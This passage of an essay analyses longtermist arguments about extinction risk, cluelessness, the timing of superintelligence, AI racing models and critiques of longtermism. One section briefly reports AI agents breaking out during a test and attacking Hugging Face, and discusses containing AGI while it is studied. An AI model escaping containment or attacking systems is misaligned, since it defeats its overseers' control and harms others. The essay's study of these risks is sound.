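People who dislike long shots might decide to be cautious about risk in general. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, argues that longtermists who do this by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes might have to favour human extinction, a conclusion they would hate.

He uses risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by Lara Buchak. One starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², so that an improvement with a 50% chance adds only 25% of its value.

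Suppose, with invented odds, that survival has a 10% chance of leading to a wonderful future worth 1 and a 1% chance of leading to an equally terrible one worth −1. The other 89% of the time, the future is no better or worse than extinction, which is worth 0. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, it has a 9% chance of the wonderful future and a 0.9% chance of the terrible one. With r(p) = p², the value is

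−1 + 0.991² + 0.09² ≈ −0.0098

If the chance of survival falls to 80%, the value rises slightly:

−1 + 0.992² + 0.08² ≈ −0.0095

A higher chance of extinction lowers ordinary expected value from 0.081 to 0.072, so a risk-neutral person would want to prevent extinction. The cautious person would prefer the higher chance of extinction, even though the wonderful future is ten times as likely as the terrible one. Squaring makes the 9% chance of the wonderful future count for less than 1%, while the 0.9% chance of the terrible one counts for about 1.8%.

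Pettigrew's result depends on the odds and on the amount of caution. It fails if the terrible future is unlikely enough or if survival usually leads to something fairly good. The calculation also leaves out the people whom extinction would kill and any rule against harming them. A cautious longtermist would do much better to make the terrible future less likely without making survival less likely. But if nobody can tell how to do that, the argument is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that risk aversion will make longtermism more moderate.

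### Not knowing which way an act points

All these calculations assume that the probabilities are known. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, from the research group Rethink Priorities, argues that our evidence usually isn't fine-grained enough to determine the probability of a very unlikely outcome, and that this is sometimes a good reason to round it down to zero. But a donor who can't tell whether her chance of helping is one in a billion or one in a trillion still knows that it is above zero. Her problem is more serious if she can't tell whether her donation will help or do harm.

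Greaves explained this difference in *Cluelessness* (2016). Suppose you help an old woman across the road. You hold up a driver for a few seconds, so he gets home a little later and conceives a different child than he otherwise would have. That child's descendants might include a tyrant or a great doctor. You have no more reason to expect one than the other, so the possibilities cancel out and you can ignore them. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

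Complex cluelessness is harder to deal with. It arises when there are real reasons to expect good long-run effects, real reasons to expect bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. For example, giving out malaria nets changes the size of the population, which affects the economy and the environment. Those effects might outweigh the lives saved, and there are serious arguments on both sides.

AI safety research provides a good example. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues published a method for training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, partly to make AI safer. OpenAI later used a version of it to train ChatGPT, whose success drew far more money into AI. A donor funding similar research today might reduce the risk in one way and raise it in another:

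net cut in risk = safety benefit − (days by which AI arrives sooner × extra risk per day)

The table uses invented figures for one grant. The changes in risk are in parts per million.

| | Optimistic | Middle | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety benefit | 20 | 8 | 2 |
| Days by which AI arrives sooner | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Extra risk per day | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Net cut in risk | 19 | −1 | −23 |

With 10¹⁴ future lives, the grant saves 1.9 billion lives on the optimistic figures and loses 2.3 billion on the pessimistic ones. On the middle figures it does slight harm, but it would do slight good if the safety benefit were 10 instead of 8. A larger future would only multiply both the possible gain and the possible loss.

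A donor could make a best guess for each figure and act on the result. Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* considers cases where the evidence doesn't support any single guess, which leaves the donor with a set of reasonable probability assignments. Under the maximality rule, she may choose any option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every assignment in the set. In this example, she may fund the research or not. Mogensen argues that the same rule might allow someone who cares about the long-run future to give to a charity that grants wishes to sick children instead of one that prevents malaria. That conclusion is hard to accept and makes the rule look too permissive.

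The rule is also very insensitive to small improvements. Suppose the grant would also save 1,000 people for certain. On the pessimistic figures it would still be worse than doing nothing, so the donor would still be free to refuse it.

Anthony DiGiovanni, in his 2025 work on what he calls unawareness, argues that the situation is even worse because people can't assign sensible probabilities to possibilities that have never occurred to them. The table includes only effects that somebody has thought of. Someone who gave money to OpenAI in 2015, when it was a nonprofit devoted to safe AI, is unlikely to have predicted a popular chatbot, a rival founded by former employees, and a dispute with two attorneys general over a profit cap. DiGiovanni concludes that if we count all consequences impartially, we usually have no justified view about whether one option is better than another.

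DiGiovanni argues that the possibilities we have missed needn't be symmetrical, so we can't ignore unknown effects on the grounds that they are as likely to be good as bad, as we can in simple cluelessness. If past safety research has often turned out to speed up AI, future surprises may do the same. But that record would also tell a donor something about the likely direction of unknown effects, and the donor could act on it, for instance by avoiding research that would also make a good product.

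Greaves leaned towards a different reply in a 2020 talk, *Evidence, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*. Since every act, including buying malaria nets, has unpredictable effects on the far future, it might be better to choose acts for those effects. Someone has then at least tried to estimate the largest part of the total. This is a fair answer to people who think that near-term charity escapes the problem, but it doesn't help the donor in the table much, because she has no estimate of that part.

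She could look for a project that is more clearly good on balance. Testing finished models for dangerous abilities seems less likely to speed up AI than research that makes models easier to use, though a company could still use the results to improve its product. She could also keep the money until she knows more, if what she would learn is worth more than what would be lost by waiting. Waiting has indirect effects too, since someone else may fund the wrong project in the meantime.

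A more radical proposal, which DiGiovanni has also worked on, is to set aside the people about whom we are clueless and decide based on the rest. A donor to malaria nets could then count the children she expects to save and leave out their unknowable effects on the year 3000. This approach would usually favour helping people soon, but it might not favour an AI safety grant, because whether the grant makes people alive today safer depends on the same unknown figures in the table.

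## Whether the stakes favour speed, caution or winning the race

A donor who can't tell whether a grant would help can keep her money, but AI developers have to work at some pace. The size of the future seems at first to favour a fast one. By Bostrom's 2003 figures, every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster loses the potential for more than ten trillion lives, even without counting digital minds. If so, settling it one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity.

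Bostrom himself drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Suppose that the resources last L years and that people would use them at an even rate. A delay of d years then wastes d/L of the total, while a cut of Δp in existential risk gains about Δp of it. The two are equal when

d = Δp × L

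If a surviving civilisation would last a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. Bostrom wrote "over 10 million" because civilisation would probably last longer than that. He concluded that for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, safety should be priority "number one, two, three and four".

### What a two-year delay costs

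Cosmic expansion puts about one part in five billion of the reachable volume out of reach each year, so a two-year delay loses about one part in 2.5 billion. If humanity has a 90% chance of a good future, the delay pays for itself when

(0.9 + Δp) × (1 − 4 × 10⁻¹⁰) > 0.9

which means that Δp has to be above 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or 0.000000036 percentage points. The stars also burn fuel in the meantime, but if they last five billion years, that only doubles the figure. Almost any useful safety work would repay such a small loss.

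However, a delay would do much more harm by prolonging other existential risks than by losing galaxies. On Ord's estimates, dangers other than AI carry an existential risk of about 7% per century, or 0.14% over two years. If safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would end those dangers on arrival, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk from AI by about 0.13 percentage points to make up for the added exposure. That is 3.5 million times the reduction needed to offset the lost galaxies.

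Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban. If a two-year pause had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, and if a great future depends on AI, the pause would have to cut the risk by about 0.9 percentage points to compensate. He adds that work might move to less scrupulous developers or to the military, or that chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advanced explosively once the pause ended. In each of these cases Δp could be negative, and then even the shortest delay would be a mistake.

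So the size of the future gives hardly any reason to hurry, but it doesn't show that slowing down is safe either.

### What the accelerationists argue

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose supporters want technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible. A user called Beff Jezos introduced it on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) explained the reasoning behind it in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

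Effective accelerationists start from a physics theory that matter tends to arrange itself to capture and disperse more energy from its surroundings. They infer that the universe favours life, then intelligence, then economies that use ever more energy. They call capitalism a form of intelligence and say that people should follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation to grow. Most of the available energy lies beyond the solar system, and they expect that minds will have to move into machines to reach it, but the movement has "no particular allegiance" to biological life.

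Jezos and bayeslord base their case against regulation on evolutionary theory. The statistician Ronald Fisher proved a theorem that the average fitness of a population rises faster when its members vary more. The two conclude from this that society should let people experiment freely instead of steering technology from above.

A reader answered the argument from physics with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back in the ecosystem. This is a good reply because how matter tends to behave can't show what anyone ought to do. The argument from evolution has a different weakness. Selection requires some members of a population to survive while others fail, and an accident that killed everyone would leave nothing to select from.

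Even someone who wants to capture as much of the universe's energy as possible has little reason to rush. A two-year delay would lose less than a billionth of that energy, while a disaster that ended civilisation would lose all of it. Jezos and bayeslord can avoid this conclusion only by saying that a civilisation of machines would do just as well without us. They come close to saying so when they dismiss the fear of unconscious "zombie" AI by claiming, without evidence, that evolution would favour conscious minds. But if machines are an acceptable replacement, that only removes a reason for caution and gives no reason for speed.

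Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* describes the futures that accelerationists and effective altruists hope for as "more or less identical". The two groups mostly disagree about how dangerous pursuing that future is and whether it matters who reaches it.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a more down-to-earth case in his 2023 manifesto, published by his investment firm, a16z. His main argument for AI is that it could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventable deaths of this kind are "a form of murder". He also writes that societies, "like sharks, grow or die", and TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* reports that he thinks the population could grow to 50 billion, only about six times what it is now, before people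 settle other planets.

The argument for speed based on deaths during a delay doesn't depend on the value of distant galaxies, and it is far stronger than the cosmic one. About 170,000 people die every day, or 124 million in two years, which is 1.6% of everyone alive. If AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a two-year delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.6 percentage points to save as many people as would die because of it. That is some 40 million times the reduction needed to make up for the galaxies lost through the delay. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of the deaths, a cut of 0.16 points would be enough.

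Andreessen is wrong to call it "murder" when people die because AI was slowed. Fortune asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives that AI might end. Limiting the most powerful general systems needn't delay a program that reads X-rays. It would delay cures that only a much more general AI could find, though the number of such cures is uncertain.

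### If only people alive now count

Bostrom noted in 2003 that the argument for putting safety ahead of almost everything else depends on counting people who don't exist yet. Someone who cares only about existing people wants humanity to survive, but also wants today's people to live long enough to benefit. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom works out how such a person should weigh these two aims. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette.

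His first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

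which is true for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

A patient can also wait for a better surgeon. In the second model, safety work lowers the risk of a launch by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying of ordinary causes. Total life expectancy if the launch comes after t years is

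(1 − e^(−mt))/m + e^(−mt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1,400

Here m is the yearly death rate before the launch, p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow.

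The middle column of the next table gives the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when risk falls by 10% a year. The last column applies the same rate of progress to someone who wants to maximise humanity's chance of a long future. For that goal, Bostrom cites a 2021 model by D. Binder, in which one should wait until another year of safety work would add no more to the chance of success than other dangers would take away. The calculation uses Ord's estimate of 7% per century for those dangers and assumes that superintelligence would end them.

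| Risk of launching today | Best wait for people alive now | Best wait for humanity's long-run survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 4 years |
| 5% | none | 19 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 32 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 41 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 46 years |

At a 5% risk, the two views differ by 19 years despite agreeing on every fact. Counting future people favours caution, so the distant future is the least helpful premise for accelerationists to appeal to.

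In Bostrom's calculations, with a 20% risk and 10% progress a year, discounting future years by 3% lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best wait falls to zero. Adding moderate risk aversion raises it to 1.1 years. Bostrom also notes that the old and the sick should want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, who can wait longer.

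The model also gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, a simplification that matters more than any of these. That rate would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. The real figure is about 62 million, because most people are young enough that their risk lies decades ahead. The model makes a short delay look about three times as deadly as it is. With the real death rate of 0.78%, and progress still at 10% a year, the risk below which people should launch at once falls from 19% to 6%. At an initial risk of 20%, the best wait grows from eight months to about ten years. Even a person who cares only about people alive today may therefore have good reason to wait.

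### Wealth and long life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about prosperity. In Bostrom's summary, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra money loses its value to people who are already rich.

To see why, let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's spending. Each year of running the AI adds growth of g and a chance δ of losing everything, so it is worth continuing as long as

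v < g ÷ δ

As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and less use for more money. Suppose growth is 10% a year, the risk of extinction is 1% a year, and v starts at 6. The planner should then stop when v reaches 10. If doubling someone's income always adds the same amount of wellbeing, this takes 40 years. By then people are 55 times as rich, and the total risk of extinction is 33%. If extra money loses its value faster (if utility equals a constant minus 1 ÷ income), v reaches 10 after only four and a half years. By then incomes have risen by 57%, and the total risk is about 4%.

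The tolerable risk of extinction in Jones's model is much higher if AI also lowers death rates. People who already live well gain little from more wealth but might gain a great deal from another century of life. Anyone who thinks AI's benefits justify a substantial chance of extinction must therefore expect AI to lengthen lives greatly, not just increase economic growth.

### An extra year or two

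Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had long opposed slowing AI development. He changed his position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent it making AI reliably do what people intend.

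Amodei didn't say how much the risk would fall, but it wouldn't have to fall very far to justify waiting. If launching today would carry a 10% risk, Bostrom's formula favours waiting only if safety work cuts that risk by about 20% a year. With the real death rate, 6% a year is enough. If waiting would "greatly reduce" the risk, it should meet the 6% threshold and probably the 20% one. Amodei hardly uses the far future in his argument and doesn't need it. His reasons for building AI are cures and prosperity, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

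Amodei and Bostrom agree that a delay is most valuable when AI systems are already powerful. Amodei compares trying to make the AI of 2023 safe to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom expects a burst of progress on safety once researchers have the real system to test, and advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". By this he means that they should reach AGI quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it widely.

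But Amodei wants to slow down before AI reaches critical levels of capability, and the Hugging Face attack supports his view. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test, so a developer that plans to pause after building AGI has to be sure it can contain the system while studying it. If AI can improve itself rapidly, the right time to pause may also be very brief.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed laws that would include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He still rejected a full stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause at once and seek an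 agreement with China. In his view, the country should resume development only if the talks fail, and then go as slowly as it can without losing the race.

### Better us than them

In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto reports that President Trump answered Amodei by saying "whoever wins AI wins". If the winner could keep control for a very long time, so much would depend on who wins that racing seems to be the right choice.

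A simple model shows what is wrong with that inference. Let V be the value of the long-run future if our side wins, and let qV be its value if the rival wins. Let w be our chance of winning, provided that nobody causes a catastrophe, and let r be the risk of a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value. The expected value is then

(1 − r) × [w + (1 − w)q] × V

Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing raises our chance of winning from 30% to 50% but also raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 15%.

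| | Chance of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Value if q = 0.8 | Value if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 30% | 10% | 0.774V | 0.585V |
| Race | 50% | 15% | 0.765V | 0.638V |

Racing is slightly the worse choice if the rival's victory is worth 80% as much as ours, and the better choice if it is worth half as much. The switch happens when this fraction, q, is about 0.76. V multiplies every entry, so its size doesn't affect the choice between two gambles on the same future, whether that future holds 10¹⁴ lives or 10⁵⁸. A large V does matter when people compare AI safety with something outside the gamble, such as malaria nets.

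The answer depends instead on q and on how much danger racing adds. If q is 0.95, the 20 extra points of winning chance justify raising the risk from 10% to 10.9% at most. The limit rises to 22% if q is 0.5, and to 46% if the rival's victory would be worth nothing. If the rival's victory would be much worse than extinction, racing could be right at almost any risk, so it matters a great deal whether people describe a rival as bad or as monstrous.

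The model assumes that the risk is the same whoever wins, but a rival might be more careless. If the risk without a race is 10% when we win and 30% when they do, and racing adds five percentage points to both, then with q at 0.8 racing is now better, by 0.685 to 0.662. A developer that really is much more careful than its rivals therefore has a better argument for staying ahead than one that only has better values.

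Anthropic relies on a version of this argument. Amodei writes that a company that builds carefully can make the total risk lower than it would be without that company, because others will copy its safety practices. He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI first, and he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". His argument works only if the spread of safety practices reduces risk more than the acceleration increases it, and he mostly asks readers to trust Anthropic's record on that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

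### When both sides race

The rival can do the same calculation. Suppose that each side that races takes 20 percentage points from the other's chance of winning and adds five points to the risk of catastrophe. If both race, their chances of winning do not change, but the risk of catastrophe rises to 20%. The table lists our value first and then the rival's, and assumes that each side values the other's victory at half its own.

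| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 0.585, 0.765 | 0.468, 0.808 |
| We race | 0.638, 0.638 | 0.520, 0.680 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both race than if both hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement that each side could verify would help them both.

If each side instead values the other's victory at q = 0.8, the dilemma disappears, because each does better by holding back whatever the other does. They don't need a treaty. Raising q may therefore be as useful as lowering the risk directly. To raise it, each side could promise to share the proceeds or to leave the other in charge of its own territory, though nobody could force the winner to keep that promise.

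A leader can also slow down and still win if the delay is shorter than its lead. Bostrom considers this one of the more attractive kinds of pause, because it needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months. Amodei would lengthen the American lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That would allow a longer pause, but it makes an agreement harder to reach. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in technology.

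### Who can judge a rival's victory

Since the size of the future cancels out, the argument for racing depends mainly on q, a number the racers choose themselves. A company's founders gain money and fame if they win, and a government gains power, so both have reasons to set q too low. Altman expressed his wish for "someone other than Google" to build AI first in 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI.

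Suppose that the US and Chinese governments each consider the other's victory half as valuable as their own. They can't both be right about what is good for the world, because each future can't be worth twice as much as the other. They may both be right about what is good for their own countries, but then they are defending a national interest and can't claim to act for the trillions of people who might live later. Neither government is asking people in Brazil or Nigeria, who would be less biased judges.

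There is real evidence for a low q in some cases. A government that jails its critics now would probably go on doing so with better tools, and if AI made its rule permanent, nobody could correct its mistakes later. Open societies at least tend to change their minds. But q compares the value of the rival's victory with the value ours would actually have, which may be less than we hope. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Amodei also sees potential for abuse of powerful AI within democracies. If our own leaders might use AI to seize power, our victory is worth less and q is higher than it looks.

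Because the formula is linear in q, someone who is unsure about q can use its average value. If they think all values between 0.5 and 1 are equally likely, they would use 0.75. In the invented example, racing then scores higher, by 0.744 to 0.743, but the difference is much too small to act on with confidence.

The argument is weakest for the most visible race, the one between American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work under the same laws and hire from the same pool of people, so it would be hard to defend a q much below 0.95 for any of them. At that level, even a large gain in the chance of winning justifies less than one extra percentage point of risk. A company that takes more risk than that to beat an American competitor can't justify it by citing the race with China, unless its lead over that competitor is what keeps China behind.

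## Whether such claims should guide decisions now

The size of the future cancels out when two sides decide whether to race, and it may not affect many other decisions either. People can check a particular decision by working out their best option twice, first counting everyone who might ever live and then counting only those alive now. If the best option is the same both times, they can act without agreeing on how many galaxies are within reach or whether digital minds would be conscious.

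### What living people would pay for

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley did the second calculation for the United States, defining a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. Ord's estimates of the danger from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war come to about 17% for the next hundred years, or 1.85% per decade. On average, then, an American alive today has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

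The package they recommend includes prototype vaccines, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. A catastrophe on this scale would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of nine billion, so for 330 million Americans the benefit is

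0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million ≈ 180,000 lives

At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, these lives are worth about $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade and discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. Americans already alive would get about 80% of that, or $517 billion, so the benefit to them alone justifies the package's cost. With less cautious assumptions (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

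The weak point is the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley don't derive. They ask the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours, and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. The package would still break even at about one in 1,600. AI safety makes up only 3% of the spending they itemise, at up to $10 billion, and would pay for itself if it prevented a catastrophe in one world out of 65,000.

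Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, looked for the best amount to spend. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. The best amount then depends on how well the money works:

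s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income that people spend on reducing the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the remaining risk, and v is the value of a person's remaining life, about 180 years' worth of consumption. If η is 0.01, δ is 1% and the spending lasts one year, s is about 1.8%.

In Jones's full model, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones concludes that people who care only about themselves should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If they also care about one future generation as large as the present one, they should spend 29.5%. He then ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. The average for selfish people was 8.1%, although in a third of the simulations the best amount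 was zero.

These percentages look far too high for Jones's assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per American, and lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The model seems to count one year of lost consumption instead of ten. The table corrects for this and keeps his other assumptions.

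| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | Best yearly spending, counting only people alive now | Counting one future generation as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | nothing | 5% of GDP |
| 2% | nothing | 12% |
| 5% | 8% | 22% |
| 10% | 16% | 30% |

With this correction, it takes a 10% risk to justify the spending Jones recommends for a 1% risk. The correction also changes the result of the test. At a 1% or 2% risk, whether to spend anything depends on whether future people count, but at 10% heavy spending is justified either way.

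Shulman and Thornley's package does so much better mainly because they expect the first dollars to reduce risk about 20 times as much as Jones expects. Nobody has measured this effect. Jones told Gilson (2026), who was writing for Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

### What needs future people to justify it

A government that treated the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad would go much further. Shulman and Thornley suggest it might pay researchers large salaries to abandon technologies with even a very small existential risk, or maintain sealed settlements of colonists trained to rebuild civilisation. It would pay for this by raising taxes and cutting Social Security, many kinds of medical care, parks and sport. They expect it would quickly lose the support of most citizens.

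Refuges, bunkers where a few people could survive a catastrophe and start again, fail the cost-benefit test too, because they would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley still support building some. They want cost-benefit analysis to include what citizens will pay to uphold their moral commitments. US agencies have occasionally done this, for example by counting what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible. If Americans would pay $5 a year each for humanity's long-term survival, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

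Shulman and Thornley argue that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strong longtermist one, because each safety measure leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen spreads and a 10% chance that its spread causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other would reduce it by only another 0.25.

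This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but "almost as much" is a guess. It is least plausible for decisions about the pace of AI development, where the far future matters a great deal. In Bostrom's timing model, at a 5% risk, people who count only the living would launch at once, while those who want humanity to last would wait 19 years.

### Limits on maximising

Even when a calculation favours the far future, people may have no duty to follow it, and may have a duty not to. *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* (Curran, 2022) describes a driverless train heading for an unconscious man. A bystander can stop it, but only by making every passenger late. If small harms add up, enough passengers would justify letting the train hit him, and hardly anyone believes that. One explanation is that nobody suffers the sum of all the delays, so each passenger's complaint must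 be weighed separately against the man's.

Curran also imagines a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. It would save 50 lives in expectation, but it would raise each person's chance of survival by only one in two million, while the treatment would raise each patient's chance from almost zero to almost one.

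Philosophers who judge by outcomes consider whether somebody will die, whoever it turns out to be. If exactly one of five people is certain to catch a deadly disease, vaccinating all five prevents a certain death, even though each person's risk was only one in five. But Arthur's catastrophe kills either everyone or no one, so his gift has only a one-in-two-million chance of saving anybody. These philosophers discount a complaint according to how likely it is that anybody will be harmed, because otherwise the slight risk of a plane crashing onto an islander would rule out air travel. Curran concludes that future people's claims are typically very weak whether we look at outcomes or at each person's own risk.

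Refusing to add up small claims can lead to more deaths. If the 100 million risks were independent of each other, the research would almost certainly save dozens of people. Someone who looked only at each individual's prospects would still treat the ten patients and let the others die.

Refusing to add up different people's complaints doesn't make things easier for AI developers either. A company that launches a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone exposes each living person to a one-in-ten risk of death without asking them. Each person's complaint about that risk is 200,000 times as strong as a complaint from the people Arthur's research would protect, and it is serious even without being added to anyone else's.

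### Whether high stakes override the limits

Longtermists such as Greaves and MacAskill reply that ordinary moral limits give way when enough is at stake. Heikkinen (2022), following Mogensen, calls this the Stakes Principle in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*. For example, it seems right to lie to a murderer if ten people will otherwise die.

In that case, each of the ten has a very strong claim. In other cases, the large stakes consist entirely of small claims. Heikkinen describes a woman, Lisa, who has $1 million to spend on medical care. She can save one person's life now, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. Someone who refuses to add up minor ailments won't agree that more is at stake with the foundation. The Stakes Principle assumes that small claims can be added up, which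 is what such people deny.

Heikkinen thinks longtermists would do better to argue against these views directly. Longtermists have some good arguments, since it seems right to save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one from death. Views that allow adding up different people's harms only when the harms are similar can accept this, but they have severe problems with risk and repeated choices.

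According to Heikkinen, Mogensen doesn't consider aggregation a serious problem for longtermism. Mogensen's own objection starts from Parfit's point that large policies change who is born, which leaves it unclear who could complain if we chose the worse future.

The reply is weakest where the stakes are large only in expectation. With 10¹⁴ future lives, a lie that improved humanity's odds by one in ten billion would save 10,000 lives on average, a thousand times as many as the lie to the murderer. By that standard, an AI company could justify misleading a regulator whenever it thought the truth might slightly delay its safety work. Greaves and MacAskill avoid this conclusion by exempting serious wrongdoing from their argument. But then they need to decide which wrongs are serious without appealing to the size of the future.

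### The political objections

Other critics object to the people who make these claims and to what the claims allow them to do. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, describes their 2024 paper on a page titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind the drive to build AGI come from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and that the eugenicists' racism, sexism and ableism are still widespread in the movement.

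The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* gives some support for this, reporting that Bostrom put "dysgenic pressures", a decline in the population's intelligence, in the same class of disaster as nuclear holocaust. This history is a good reason to ask whose idea of a better person, or a worthy successor, developers would build into their systems. But an idea's origin can't show that it is false, and Shulman and Thornley's calculations don't depend on transhumanism.

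Gebru and Torres also argue that these movements neglect present harm. They say AGI projects produce systems that hurt marginalised groups, while developers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. The philosopher Alice Crary, quoted in The New Republic, has accused effective altruism of "perpetuating the institutions that reliably produce the ills they address". She objects to a way of giving in which donors relieve as much suffering per dollar as they can and consider it a waste of time to dwell on its causes.

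The cuts to pensions and medical care that Shulman and Thornley describe are good evidence for the charge of neglect, since both men are sympathetic to longtermism. But no government has made those cuts, and protecting the far future has so far taken very little money from anyone. Shulman and Thornley estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, whereas SpaceX's AI business alone invested $12.7 billion in 2025. Gebru and Torres also blame the same ideas for the building of AI. They may be partly right about Musk, but profit and the hope of curing diseases would attract developers anyway.

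The evidence is better for the charge that a few people are deciding for everyone else without their consent. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that promises about AGI displace democratic oversight and make private companies look like the rightful guardians of humanity's future. Musk alone would control SpaceX, and the public has never voted on how much risk an AI company may take. Shulman and Thornley share some of this worry, writing that longtermists with "imperfectly accountable power" might use the government to impose burdens on living people.

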